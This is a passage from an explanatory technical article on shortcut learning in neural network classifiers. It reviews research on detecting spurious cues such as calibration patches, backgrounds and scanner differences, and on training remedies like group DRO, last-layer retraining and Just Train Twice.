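The third row gives the argument that such pixels are valid statistical evidence. A new network, trained from scratch on the pixels the original network chose, learned patterns that also held in test images. Those pixels should not have helped if the original network were merely overconfident on strange inputs. A few blue pixels, for example, can indicate sky and thus an airplane or a bird. Such patterns work throughout the dataset because all its images come from the same source, but they may fail elsewhere.

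This argument has a weakness because the original network processed the whole image before the procedure chose the pixels, so their arrangement may reveal that network's answer. Randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem, which makes the last row safer evidence. It shows that scattered pixels contain enough information for accuracy five times better than chance, though far below 95%.

Results on ImageNet were similar. A network trained on a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for a network trained on full images. The pixels sufficient for a confident classification were often near the border, away from the object. For a pizza, they showed the plate's outline and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo. This shows that the network can recognize the pizza image without seeing the pizza, but it does not prove that the network ignores the pizza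 when it is visible.

The sufficient pixels also differed between networks. When Carter and colleagues gave one network's selected pixels to another with the same design but different starting weights, the second network's accuracy was only 25.8%. This fits the idea that networks with different random starting weights learn different features, though not necessarily core ones. Ensembles needed more pixels to make confident predictions, and the researchers consider them a partial remedy. Randomly hiding 20% of the pixels in training and testing also increased the number needed. Hiding pixels lowered the 18-layer network's accuracy on ordinary images by one point but raised its accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images from 75.1% to 80.4%.

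### Removing the decisive regions

Hiding parts of training images can also help a network learn more features. In *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, Oh and Yun (2024) analysed a two-layer network trained on images that each contain one class feature and noise. With ordinary training, the network learns the common features but memorises the noise in images with rarer features. Cutout, which blanks out random regions, sometimes hides the strongest noise, so the network learns some of the rarer features too. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion, and in the theory it leads the network to learn every feature.

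Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, deliberately choose which image regions to remove. They give the example of a swan, which a network should recognise by its head, neck or wings but may recognise by only one of them. For each selected training image, their method picks a similar rival class, then searches for the regions whose removal most favours the rival over the correct class. It fills these regions with a mixture of a smoothed version of the image, a blurred version and the average colour. If this makes the network less confident in its answer without changing the answer, the method adds the altered image to the training data under its original label.

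The largest gains came from CLIP, trained on ImageNet and tested on photographs, artistic renditions and sketches:

| Training method | Photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 31.6% | 33.9% |
| Decisive regions removed, without the mixed filling | 72.4% | 34.8% | 35.9% |
| Decisive regions removed, with the mixed filling | 77.1% | 49.7% | 38.0% |

On renditions, 15 of the 18 points gained came from the filling. Chen and colleagues do not report a test with the same filling in random regions, so the choice of regions may matter less than the overall result suggests. They also kept CLIP's image features fixed and trained only a final layer, so the network could not learn new features. A residual network whose features could change gained only 1.6 points on renditions, 1.1 on sketches and none on ordinary photographs.

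The method could also strengthen a shortcut. If a network recognises a cat by its shape, the decisive region is the cat, and hiding it leaves a picture of a living room labelled "cat". Checking that the network's answer stays the same might not exclude this picture, because the room alone may be enough for the network to answer "cat".

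## How shortcuts are detected

An investigator who suspects that a network relies on a particular cue can change that cue and see whether the network's answers change. Otherwise, the investigator has to look for possible shortcuts in the network's errors, in explanations of its answers, or in its training history, which is less reliable. Some checks need only the dataset, so investigators can run them before training.

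### Testing a suspected cue

The simplest test uses counterexamples. If the suspected cue is the background, the investigator compares accuracy on pictures of cats outdoors and dogs indoors with accuracy on pictures of cats indoors and dogs outdoors. Lower accuracy on the counterexamples is consistent with a shortcut, but the two sets of pictures may differ in other ways too. For example, pneumothoraces without a chest drain may be smaller than those with one.

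Changing only the cue avoids this problem. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, did this with photographs of skin lesions. In their training data, 47% of the benign images showed a coloured calibration patch, but none of the 1,571 malignant ones did. They pasted patches into malignant test images, which gave them 821 with a patch and 821 without. An 18-layer residual network recognised 57% of the malignant lesions without a patch and 37% of those with one.

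Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, express such a result as a spurious score:

$$P\big(f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the cue, $x + c$ is the same image with the cue added, $f$ gives the network's answer and $j$ is the class that the cue goes with in training. The score is the share of images not already classified as $j$ that switch to $j$ when the cue is added. In the skin example, if both test groups show the same lesions, at least 20 of every 57 correct answers switched to "benign", so the score for malignant lesions is at least 0.35.

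If editing a cue changes the network's answer, the edit influenced the network on that image. This proves that the network used the cue only if the edit changed nothing else. A pasted patch also hides some skin and has sharp edges, so a plain grey patch of the same size would be a useful control. Judging whether the cue is spurious requires knowledge of the subject, because removing a legitimate cue, such as the animal in a picture of one, would also change the answer.

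A network may rely on a cue even if altering that cue leaves its answer unchanged, because another cue may still support the same answer, as in UrbanCars. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence than a changed one. The network's probabilities can reveal an influence too small to change the answer.

Editing an image can also cause errors. *SpurLens*, a study of multimodal models (language models that also accept images), removed the parts of photographs that showed a certain object. The Qwen2-VL model still reported the object in 35.3% of the photographs with a related cue and in 15.1% of those without. On intact photographs that had never contained the object, the rates were 13.5% and 1.8%. The cue raised the error rate in both tests, but damage to the images probably caused some of the errors on the edited photographs.

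### Looking for the cue in single neurons

Once the investigator knows the cue, they can ask which parts of the network respond to it. Le and colleagues' neuron spurious score measures how much of the region that activates a neuron lies on the cue:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|B_{ij} \cap M_j|}{|B_{ij}|}$$

The set $B_{ij}$ contains the pixels in image $j$ that most affect neuron $i$, according to a heat map, and $M_j$ contains the pixels that the cue covers. The neuron's score for that image is the fraction of $B_{ij}$ that lies in $M_j$. If $B_{ij}$ has 200 pixels and 150 of them lie on the calibration patch, the score is 0.75. Somebody has to outline the cue in each image to compute the score, so this method can't find cues that nobody has noticed.

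In the residual network, the last-layer neurons had scores from 0 to 0.8. Some responded consistently to the patch and some to the lesion, while those with intermediate scores responded to the patch in some images and the lesion in others. Le and colleagues disconnected the neurons with scores above 0.7, but accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose only from 37% to 40%.

The score measures where a neuron responds but not how much the network relies on that neuron. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small squares, had a lower average score than the residual network (0.23 against 0.40), yet it recognised only 16% of the malignant lesions with a patch. One method of retraining the residual network's last layer raised its accuracy on these lesions to 71% but barely changed its average score, which was 0.39 afterwards.

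The score also depends on the size of the cue, because a neuron that responded to random places would have a score equal to the share of the image that the cue covers. A moderate score is therefore stronger evidence that a neuron responds to the cue when the cue is a small patch than when it is the background of a bird picture.

Le and colleagues also searched for a larger component that handled the patch. When they removed one, the network treated images with and without a patch almost alike, but its accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. The component evidently also carried information about the lesions.

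### Clustering the errors

An investigator who doesn't suspect a particular cue may still find one by examining the network's errors. Slice discovery searches held-out data for groups of similar examples, or slices, on which the network does badly. Usually, the investigator records the network's internal representation of each example, which is the list of numbers that the last layer turns into a label. An algorithm clusters examples with similar lists, and the investigator looks for something that the examples in high-error clusters share. Some training methods also use such clusters as estimated groups.

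Clustering partly separated X-rays with chest drains from those without in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study. In Le and colleagues' study, skin images clustered by patch and bird images by background. Each class split into clusters by cue in the residual network, while in the vision transformer, images with the same cue lay close together even when their classes differed.

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that clustering a network's internal representations may miss the cause of its failures. During training, the network learns to ignore variation that does not help it predict the label, so its representations may suppress the irregularity that causes it to fail, such as unusual noise or blur.

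The objection seems stronger for unfamiliar image quality than for shortcuts. The last layer computes the label from the internal representation, so a cue can affect the label only if it affects the representation. Stojnić and colleagues found that JPEG compression settings were hard to detect in deeper layers after ordinary training, but became detectable when the settings were correlated with the classes during training. Even so, a clustering algorithm may miss a cue that changes only a few of the numbers in the representation.

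Halimi and colleagues propose clustering the images by their frequency content instead, without using the network. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that capture large shapes to fine ones that capture edges and noise. For each frequency $k$, they average the strength of the waves over all directions:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{m_k}\sum_{i=1}^{m_k} a_{k,i}$$

Here $m_k$ is the number of waves with frequency $k$, and $a_{k,i}$ is the strength of the $i$-th wave. This gives each image a profile. The distance between two profiles is one minus their correlation, so it depends on their shape, not their overall strength. The algorithm repeatedly merges the closest clusters of profiles, and the researchers pool all clusters with fewer than ten images into an outlier group.

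In one study, researchers trained networks on about 39,000 X-rays per condition from one American hospital's collection and tested them on three other collections. For detecting fluid around the lungs in the CXR14 images, the AUC was 0.835 overall and 0.645 in the outlier group. Dividing the same images by age, sex or the direction of the X-ray beam gave AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863, so comparing those groups would not have revealed the weakness.

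Across three conditions and three outside collections, the outlier group had a lower AUC than the whole test set in seven of nine cases and a higher one in two. Its AUC differed from that of the whole test set by an average of 0.103, compared with 0.077 and 0.053 for the groups selected by two existing methods of detecting unusual images. But Halimi and colleagues did not compare their method with clustering by internal representation, so these results do not test their objection. A low AUC on images with unusual frequencies may also result from poor image quality rather than a shortcut.

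### Attribution maps

An attribution map is a heat map of how much each pixel influences the network's answer. The simplest version calculates how much the network's score for a class would change if a pixel's value changed slightly. If the map for a picture of a cat highlights the sofa, the network may be using the room to identify the cat.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps help people who do not know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a text tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class. They used the spurious score to confirm that each "defective" network relied on the planted cue (a score above 0.85) and that each "sound" one did not (below 0.1).

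For images with the tag, they compared each network's map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A similarity of 1 means that the maps are identical, and two unrelated images score close to 0. These are the results for the simplest attribution method:

| Images | Defective network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knees | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps often highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the network did not. For the dogs, the sound network's maps were even closer to the ideal map than those of the network that relied on the tag. A user who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily reject a sound network. All the attribution methods struggled to show reliance on the blurred background.

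A more basic difficulty is that a map can highlight a cue only if the image contains it, and someone who does not suspect the tag has no reason to choose images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on hand X-rays without the tag and found a similarity of 0.37. The maps differed, but someone who has only the defective network has no other maps to compare with its own.

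They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of the participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. These are the median ratings for defective classifiers:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
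| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |

The concept test measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as stripes, defined by example images. Only people who had both this test and a warning clearly rejected the defective classifiers. The maps helped somewhat, since people without a warning gave sound classifiers a median rating of 4 and defective ones a median of 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital would want a clearer sign that a classifier is defective.

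### Following the training

Images that a network learns late or never may have something in common. A data map plots each image by the average probability that the network assigns to the correct label over all passes through the training data, and by how much that probability varies. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) made such maps for pneumothorax in PadChest, the Spanish collection of X-rays taken with scanners from two manufacturers.

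The network was trained on images from two scanners, one made by Imaging Dynamics and the other by Philips. Three test images of pneumothorax stood out because the network gave the correct label a low probability throughout training. All three came from the Imaging Dynamics scanner, which supplied about half the training images but only 36 of the 306 pneumothorax cases. Pneumothorax was therefore about 7.5 times as common in the Philips images.

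Sourget and colleagues then trained a network on Philips images alone. The three Imaging Dynamics images no longer stood out, although the training data included no images from that scanner. This suggests that training on images from both scanners had taught the network to treat Imaging Dynamics images as healthy. Adding the second scanner's images linked scanner to label, much as adding purple circles linked shape to label.

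Three images are very little evidence. Hackstein and Bender calculate that a quarter of all irrelevant yes-or-no properties would be the same in three images by chance, and these three patients were all men. Training only on men did not change the pattern, so sex is a less likely explanation. In a much larger sample, healthy patients' images also separated by scanner.

### Proposing and verifying cues in text

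With the methods described so far, a person must guess what the suspicious examples have in common. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step for text, then tests whether the network uses the proposed cue. Its main task was MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words often accompany contradictions.

A language model first reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a short computer expression that is true or false for any text. Another language model checks that the expression matches its description.

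A statistical filter then looks for patterns that are associated with a label. It divides the examples into two parts and keeps a pattern only if the association appears in both. The patterns it keeps are properties of the data, but the classifier may not use them.

The next step examines texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. If $b$ is the pattern, $k$ the label that usually goes with it, $y$ the correct label and $\hat{y}$ the classifier's answer, the rate of interest is

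$$r = P(\hat{y} = k \mid b \text{ present},\ y \neq k).$$

Suppose most sentence pairs containing "never" are contradictions. If the classifier wrongly labels 12% of the other pairs containing "never" as contradictions, and only 4% of a control group without the word, it may be using the word. But pairs containing "never" may also differ in other ways, such as being harder to understand.

Counterfactual edits test whether a classifier relies on a pattern. GPT-4o rewrites a text to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The computer expression confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the label still holds. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as verified if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for label $k$ by an average of more than three percentage points and the drop is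 statistically significant.

They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, as classifiers:

| Task | Patterns tested | Verified for BERT | Verified for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Toxic comments | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sentiment, SST-2 | 5 | 0 | not tested |
| Sentiment, IMDB | 8 | 0 | not tested |

The MultiNLI patterns included word overlap between the sentences and negation, which researchers already knew to be cues. Having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, but this pattern failed for both classifiers. A strong correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show that a classifier relies on it.

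For toxic comments, six of the ten patterns contained words for demographic groups. These six patterns covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, although the procedure had no access to those annotations. A simpler search for the single words most associated with toxicity found only insults.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected the zeros for sentiment because words such as "excellent" are part of what the task measures. Even if the classifier relied on such words, the edits could hardly have shown it, because GPT-4o had to express the same sentiment in other words to keep the label, and the classifier could use those instead.

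The edits also limit how small an effect the procedure can detect. In a human check, 94 of 100 edits preserved the correct label. If the other six changed it, the classifier's probability should change, and these cases alone could lower the average by as much as six points, twice the threshold. Edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of any one pattern. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited the toxic comments one pattern at a time, they verified nine of the ten patterns for BERT.

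The procedure cannot find a cue, such as tone or topic, that does not fit into a simple expression.

### Searching for cues in multimodal models

*SpurLens* uses a similar search for images, but does not edit them. For each target object, the researchers use GPT-4 to list things that often appear near it, such as a road near a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly each cue is present. The researchers take the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking, ask a multimodal model whether the target is present, and compare the answers for the two groups. They keep the cue with the largest gap between the groups.

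On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised the target in 88.0% of photographs with the strongest cue and 67.6% of those without the cue. The corresponding figures for Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, were 96.9% and 86.4%. When the target was absent, GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported it in 11.2% of photographs with the cue and 1.4% of those without the cue. For LLaVA, a bird feeder was the cue most likely to make the model report a bird that was not there.

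Ravuru and Srivastava object that *SpurLens* measures a correlation and not the effect of the cue. A fire hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or partly hidden, which would make it harder to recognise in any surroundings. The objection is weaker for cases where the model reports an object that is absent, because an absent hydrant cannot be small or hidden. Choosing the largest of many gaps also exaggerates its size, although a comparison with random rankings indicated that the gaps were not just noise.

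### Auditing the dataset

An audit looks for likely shortcuts before anyone trains a classifier. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes skin images that two clinics took with different cameras. One clinic specialised in cancer and often placed a ruler beside the lesion, so a network could learn to associate both the ruler and that clinic's camera with cancer.

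The tool in that report is G-AUDIT, which Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It takes the properties on record for each example, such as age or clinic, and calculates two numbers for each property. Utility is how much the property $A$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

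$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where $H$ is entropy. Detectability is how well a separate network can work out the property from the image. The two numbers correspond roughly to predictivity and availability.

A network might identify images from the cancer clinic by their tumours, which would not make the clinic a shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate networks on the malignant and benign images, so that the diagnosis cannot reveal the clinic.

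They audited 25,331 skin images. These are some of the results, on scales where 0 means no information:

| Property | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The network could detect an image's original height even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. Height and year are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic, both of which leave other traces in the image.

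With two equally common classes, a yes-or-no mark with a utility of only 0.05 would match the label in about 63% of images, which is close to the imbalance at which Bender and colleagues found bias towards one imaging device. To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues planted an obvious mark with the same utility as the real properties and reversed its link to the label in the test set. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This drop is close to a worst case, since most real cues are harder to detect and few links reverse completely.

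The audit can only test properties that somebody has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have found the chest drains automatically, but a radiologist had to label the drains by hand before anyone could measure their effect. A high score does not necessarily indicate a shortcut, because a property such as age may legitimately help with the diagnosis.

General measures of variety are a weaker check. Sourget and colleagues compared several on PadChest. The measures of image variety that need no reference data did not reliably predict which training set would give the best classifier. A measure that compares the training images with the test images did better, but it requires a suitable test set.

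### Held-out data with the same gap

Many of these methods need held-out examples on which the shortcut fails. In the original cat and dog table, a classifier that relies on the background correctly labels every picture in a random test split. Slice discovery then has no errors to cluster, a data map may show no pictures that are hard for the network, and there are no pictures whose background doesn't match the label.

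Halimi and colleagues found that their X-ray network often did much worse than average on the outlier group in outside collections, but the group did not stand out in test images from the collection used for training. They explain that the network had learned to handle the full range of images in that collection. Any shortcuts it had learned may also have still worked there.

A few counterexamples are not enough to establish a shortcut either. A classifier that is right on 63% of such images would still get three out of three wrong about 5% of the time.

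Investigators can create missing examples by editing existing ones. Le and colleagues had no images of malignant lesions with a calibration patch, so they made some, but they could do so only because they already suspected the patch. If somebody has recorded a property, an audit can show that it never appears with a particular label, even when there are no classifier errors to study. If nobody has recorded or suspects the property, investigators need data from elsewhere, such as another hospital, where the link between the property and the label may not hold.

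## Removing a shortcut when counterexamples exist

Counterexamples already in the data are often enough to weaken a shortcut. In the version of the cat and dog set with a 95% match, 500 of the 10,000 pictures show a cat outdoors or a dog indoors. Ordinary training makes poor use of these pictures because they add little to the average loss and the network can memorise them. Most remedies give them more influence on training, and differ mainly in whether someone must first identify them.

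### Balancing the groups

Balancing requires group labels, which record the group each example belongs to. An engineer who has them can reweight the data, multiplying each example's loss by a weight that makes every group count equally (19 for the counterexamples here). The engineer can also subsample, discarding random examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. This keeps some examples of every group, unlike discarding a whole group, which helped networks label blond men. Subsampling leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds (56 from each of four groups) and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA.

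Subsampling suits large networks better than reweighting does, even though it discards more than 95% of the data. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that larger networks had a higher worst-group error with reweighting and a lower one with subsampling. On CelebA, a large network trained on a subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small network trained with reweighting, and their average errors were almost the same. Subsampling removes the correlation from the training data. Reweighting has little effect on a large network because the network can fit every training example, and once all the losses are close to zero, multiplying some of them by 19 changes little.

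Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that both kinds of balancing did about as well as the specialised methods of the time. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Reweighting sets the weights in advance from the group sizes, but a small group is not always the hardest to learn. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) uses the losses instead. Sagawa and colleagues train the network to minimize

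$$\max_{g} \ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Empirical risk minimization lowers the average loss over all examples, whereas this lowers the average loss within whichever group has the highest.

Jumping from one worst group to another makes training unstable. The algorithm therefore gives each group a weight $q_g$ and shifts the weights gradually towards groups with a high loss $L_g$:

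$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weights move. With invented losses and $\eta = 1$, two updates look like this:

| Group | Loss | Starting weight | After one update | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
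| Waterbird on water | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

This example holds the losses fixed to simplify the arithmetic. In real training, the extra weight would lower the loss on waterbirds on land until another group had a higher loss. Real step sizes are also much smaller. With $\eta = 0.01$, the first update would raise the largest weight only from 0.25 to 0.253.

Group DRO has the same weakness as reweighting, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with a much stronger penalty on large weights than usual, which stops the network from memorising. These are the worst-group accuracies on new images:

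| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual penalty | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% |

The strong penalty made ordinary training worse. When a network cannot fit every example, it gets the lowest average loss by fitting the rare group poorly. Group DRO prevents this by minimizing the loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

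The model still overfits small groups more, so Sagawa and colleagues also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

With careful tuning of both methods, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and reweighting reached 88.0%. The difference was larger on MultiNLI, the sentence pairs with negation words, where group DRO reached 77.7% and reweighting reached 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training (66.4%). Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the fixed weights overemphasised the rare group in MultiNLI at the expense of the others.

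### Retraining only the last layer

Both approaches change how the whole network is trained, but Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that ordinary training is usually good enough for much of it. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, first trains the network as usual on the full, skewed dataset. It then discards the last layer, freezes the rest, and trains a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

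Fitting the new layer is an ordinary logistic regression. Kirichenko and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the weights of unneeded features to zero, repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results. Reusing training examples for this step worked less well than using held-out ones, probably because the network has memorised the training counterexamples, so its features already separate them without using much information about the bird.

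The method can only work if the frozen layers still respond to the core feature. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

| Training images with the matching background | Usual test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
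| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the last row had never trained on a counterexample, yet it recognised the birds about as well as the others once the background no longer misled it. This is strong evidence that it had the features for birds but gave them too little weight. Some of those features may have come from its earlier training on ImageNet, which contains many images of birds.

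Results without such pretraining were more mixed. Like Shah and colleagues, Kirichenko and colleagues joined an easy digit to a harder image. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the harder image if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but did much worse with photographs of cars and trucks. When 1% or 5% of the training examples were counterexamples, a new last layer recovered all three kinds of image almost completely. Networks can therefore make predictions without using a complex feature, as Shah and colleagues found, but sometimes still represent it internally.

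Du found a similar limit with the coupled digits and photographs, where each digit narrowed the label to two classes. The training set contained no counterexamples, but retraining the last layer on data that contained every combination raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, about halfway to the 87.75% that a network reached after training on the photographs alone. The network still lacked finer distinctions, such as the one between cats and dogs, and Du suggests that this information may get lost in the intermediate layers.

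If so, earlier layers may still hold some of it. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) extends the reweighting to features from all layers, although most of the features it selected came from the deeper layers.

Even where the features survive, retraining only the last layer has a limited effect. Kirichenko and colleagues used texture-free images to retrain the last layer of an ImageNet network that tended to classify by texture. When shape and texture indicated different classes, the share of its answers based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training all the layers on the same images gave 81.4%.

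### Using the network's mistakes

Labelling the groups in a large training set is expensive, and sometimes nobody knows what the shortcut cue is. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a network's mistakes in place of group labels. They train one network briefly and collect the training examples it gets wrong, then train a second network on the same data with each of those examples repeated several times.

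This method relies on the network learning the shortcut first. If it learns the background before the animal, its early mistakes will mostly be cats outdoors and dogs indoors. If the network trains for too long, it will memorise the counterexamples and there will be no mistakes left to collect.

Garg and colleagues derive how many of the mistakes are counterexamples. Suppose that the cue matches the label in a share $\rho$ of the examples, and that the network departs from the cue in a share $\epsilon$ of cases. With two classes, the share of counterexamples among the mistakes is

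$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this share is 72%. In the set of 10,000 cats and dogs, the mistakes would include 490 counterexamples and 190 ordinary pictures. If only 0.5% of the pictures were counterexamples, the share would fall to 20%, and most of the pictures repeated in the second network's training would be ones that were difficult for other reasons.

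On average across four image and text tasks, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. This gain closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. Liu and colleagues still needed group labels for a small validation set to decide how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassified when training the second. Kirichenko and colleagues object that someone who has such labels should also use them to train the model, as last-layer retraining does.

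Garg and colleagues' own method needs no group labels, even for validation. It splits each class into an "easy" branch for examples the network gets right and a "hard" branch for those it gets wrong, trains a separate output for each branch, and repeats the split if that seems to help. It then assigns a new image the class of the highest-scoring output. On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82.2% of the landbirds on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. The method assumes that the network learns the shortcut first, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it fails to isolate a rare group whose features are easy to learn.

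### Clusters as estimated groups

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) estimate the groups by clustering. They train an ordinary network, cluster its internal features separately within each class, and use the clusters as groups for group DRO. Standard clustering often missed small groups, which tend to be the ones that need help, so they first make too many clusters and then filter out the spurious ones.

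The method makes no direct assumption about the order of learning, but it does require the network's features to separate the subclasses. Sohoni and colleagues argue that the features will do this, at least partly, whenever accuracy differs greatly between subclasses, because if the last layer received identical features for two subclasses, the network would do equally well on both.

Even when subclasses are partly separated, the clusters may be inaccurate. Across four datasets, the method reduced the error on the worst subclass by 22% on average, compared with 51% for group DRO with the true groups. Some subclasses are also hard to classify because they resemble another class, and better group labels would not remove that difficulty.

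### Scoring examples by two kinds of difficulty

A picture of an animal can be hard to learn because the background is misleading or because the animal is hard to recognise. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, try to score these two kinds of difficulty separately, then keep only a small part of the dataset.

Their first network learns mainly from examples with a low loss, which makes it rely more on the shortcut. They freeze this network and add the logarithm of its probabilities to the output of a second network during training. The loss is then small on examples the first network already gets right, so the second learns mainly from examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Each network gives every example a score, its average loss over training, which stands in for how much the network has to memorise that example.

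To build the smaller dataset, Fazla and Hashemi first take examples that were hard for the shortcut network. They fill the remaining places with examples that span a range of difficulty on the second score, then train an ordinary classifier on the resulting dataset.

The assumption about order is explicit here. Their theorem says that the shortcut dominates early training if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

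where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and core features, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples that follow the shortcut. At 95%, the shortcut feature has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. At 75%, it has to be twice as strong, so weaker correlations are harder to detect in this way.

Training on 10% of the data gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 81.2% for training on all the data with balanced classes. Most of this gain probably comes from a better balance between counterexamples and images that fit the shortcut. The smaller dataset has about 480 images and Waterbirds has 240 counterexamples, so the two kinds of image would be equally common if it included every counterexample. A random selection of the same size with equal groups, which requires group labels, reached 92.7%.

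### Fifty labelled pictures

An engineer who knows the shortcut may need very few labels to remove it. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the trained classifier unchanged and edit the features that reach its last layer. A single neuron often responds to both the shortcut and the core feature, so switching it off would also remove information about the core feature. They therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that re-expresses the features through a larger number of units, with only a few active for any image, so that ideally each unit represents one thing.

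Ahsan and colleagues measure how strongly each unit's activity correlates with the cue's presence in the labelled pictures. They set the 1% of units with the highest correlation to zero, convert the rest back into ordinary features, and classify the image with the original last layer.

They tested this on skin images in which half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them but only 0.5% of the malignant ones did. They used 50 labelled pictures, 25 with a patch and 25 without. Because all 50 were benign, the diagnosis could not explain why a unit's activation varied with the patch. The method raised the worst-group accuracy of a 50-layer residual network from 33.5% to 74.3%. Last-layer retraining with 25 pictures from each of the four groups reached only 20.6%, below the original 33.5%, and needed 200 per group to reach 73.0%.

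The result depends on the network. On Waterbirds with the older AlexNet, the autoencoder method used 50 labels and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to 45.6%, while last-layer retraining with 25 labels per group reached 58.4%. The autoencoder may have separated bird and background less cleanly for AlexNet.

### Generating more counterexamples

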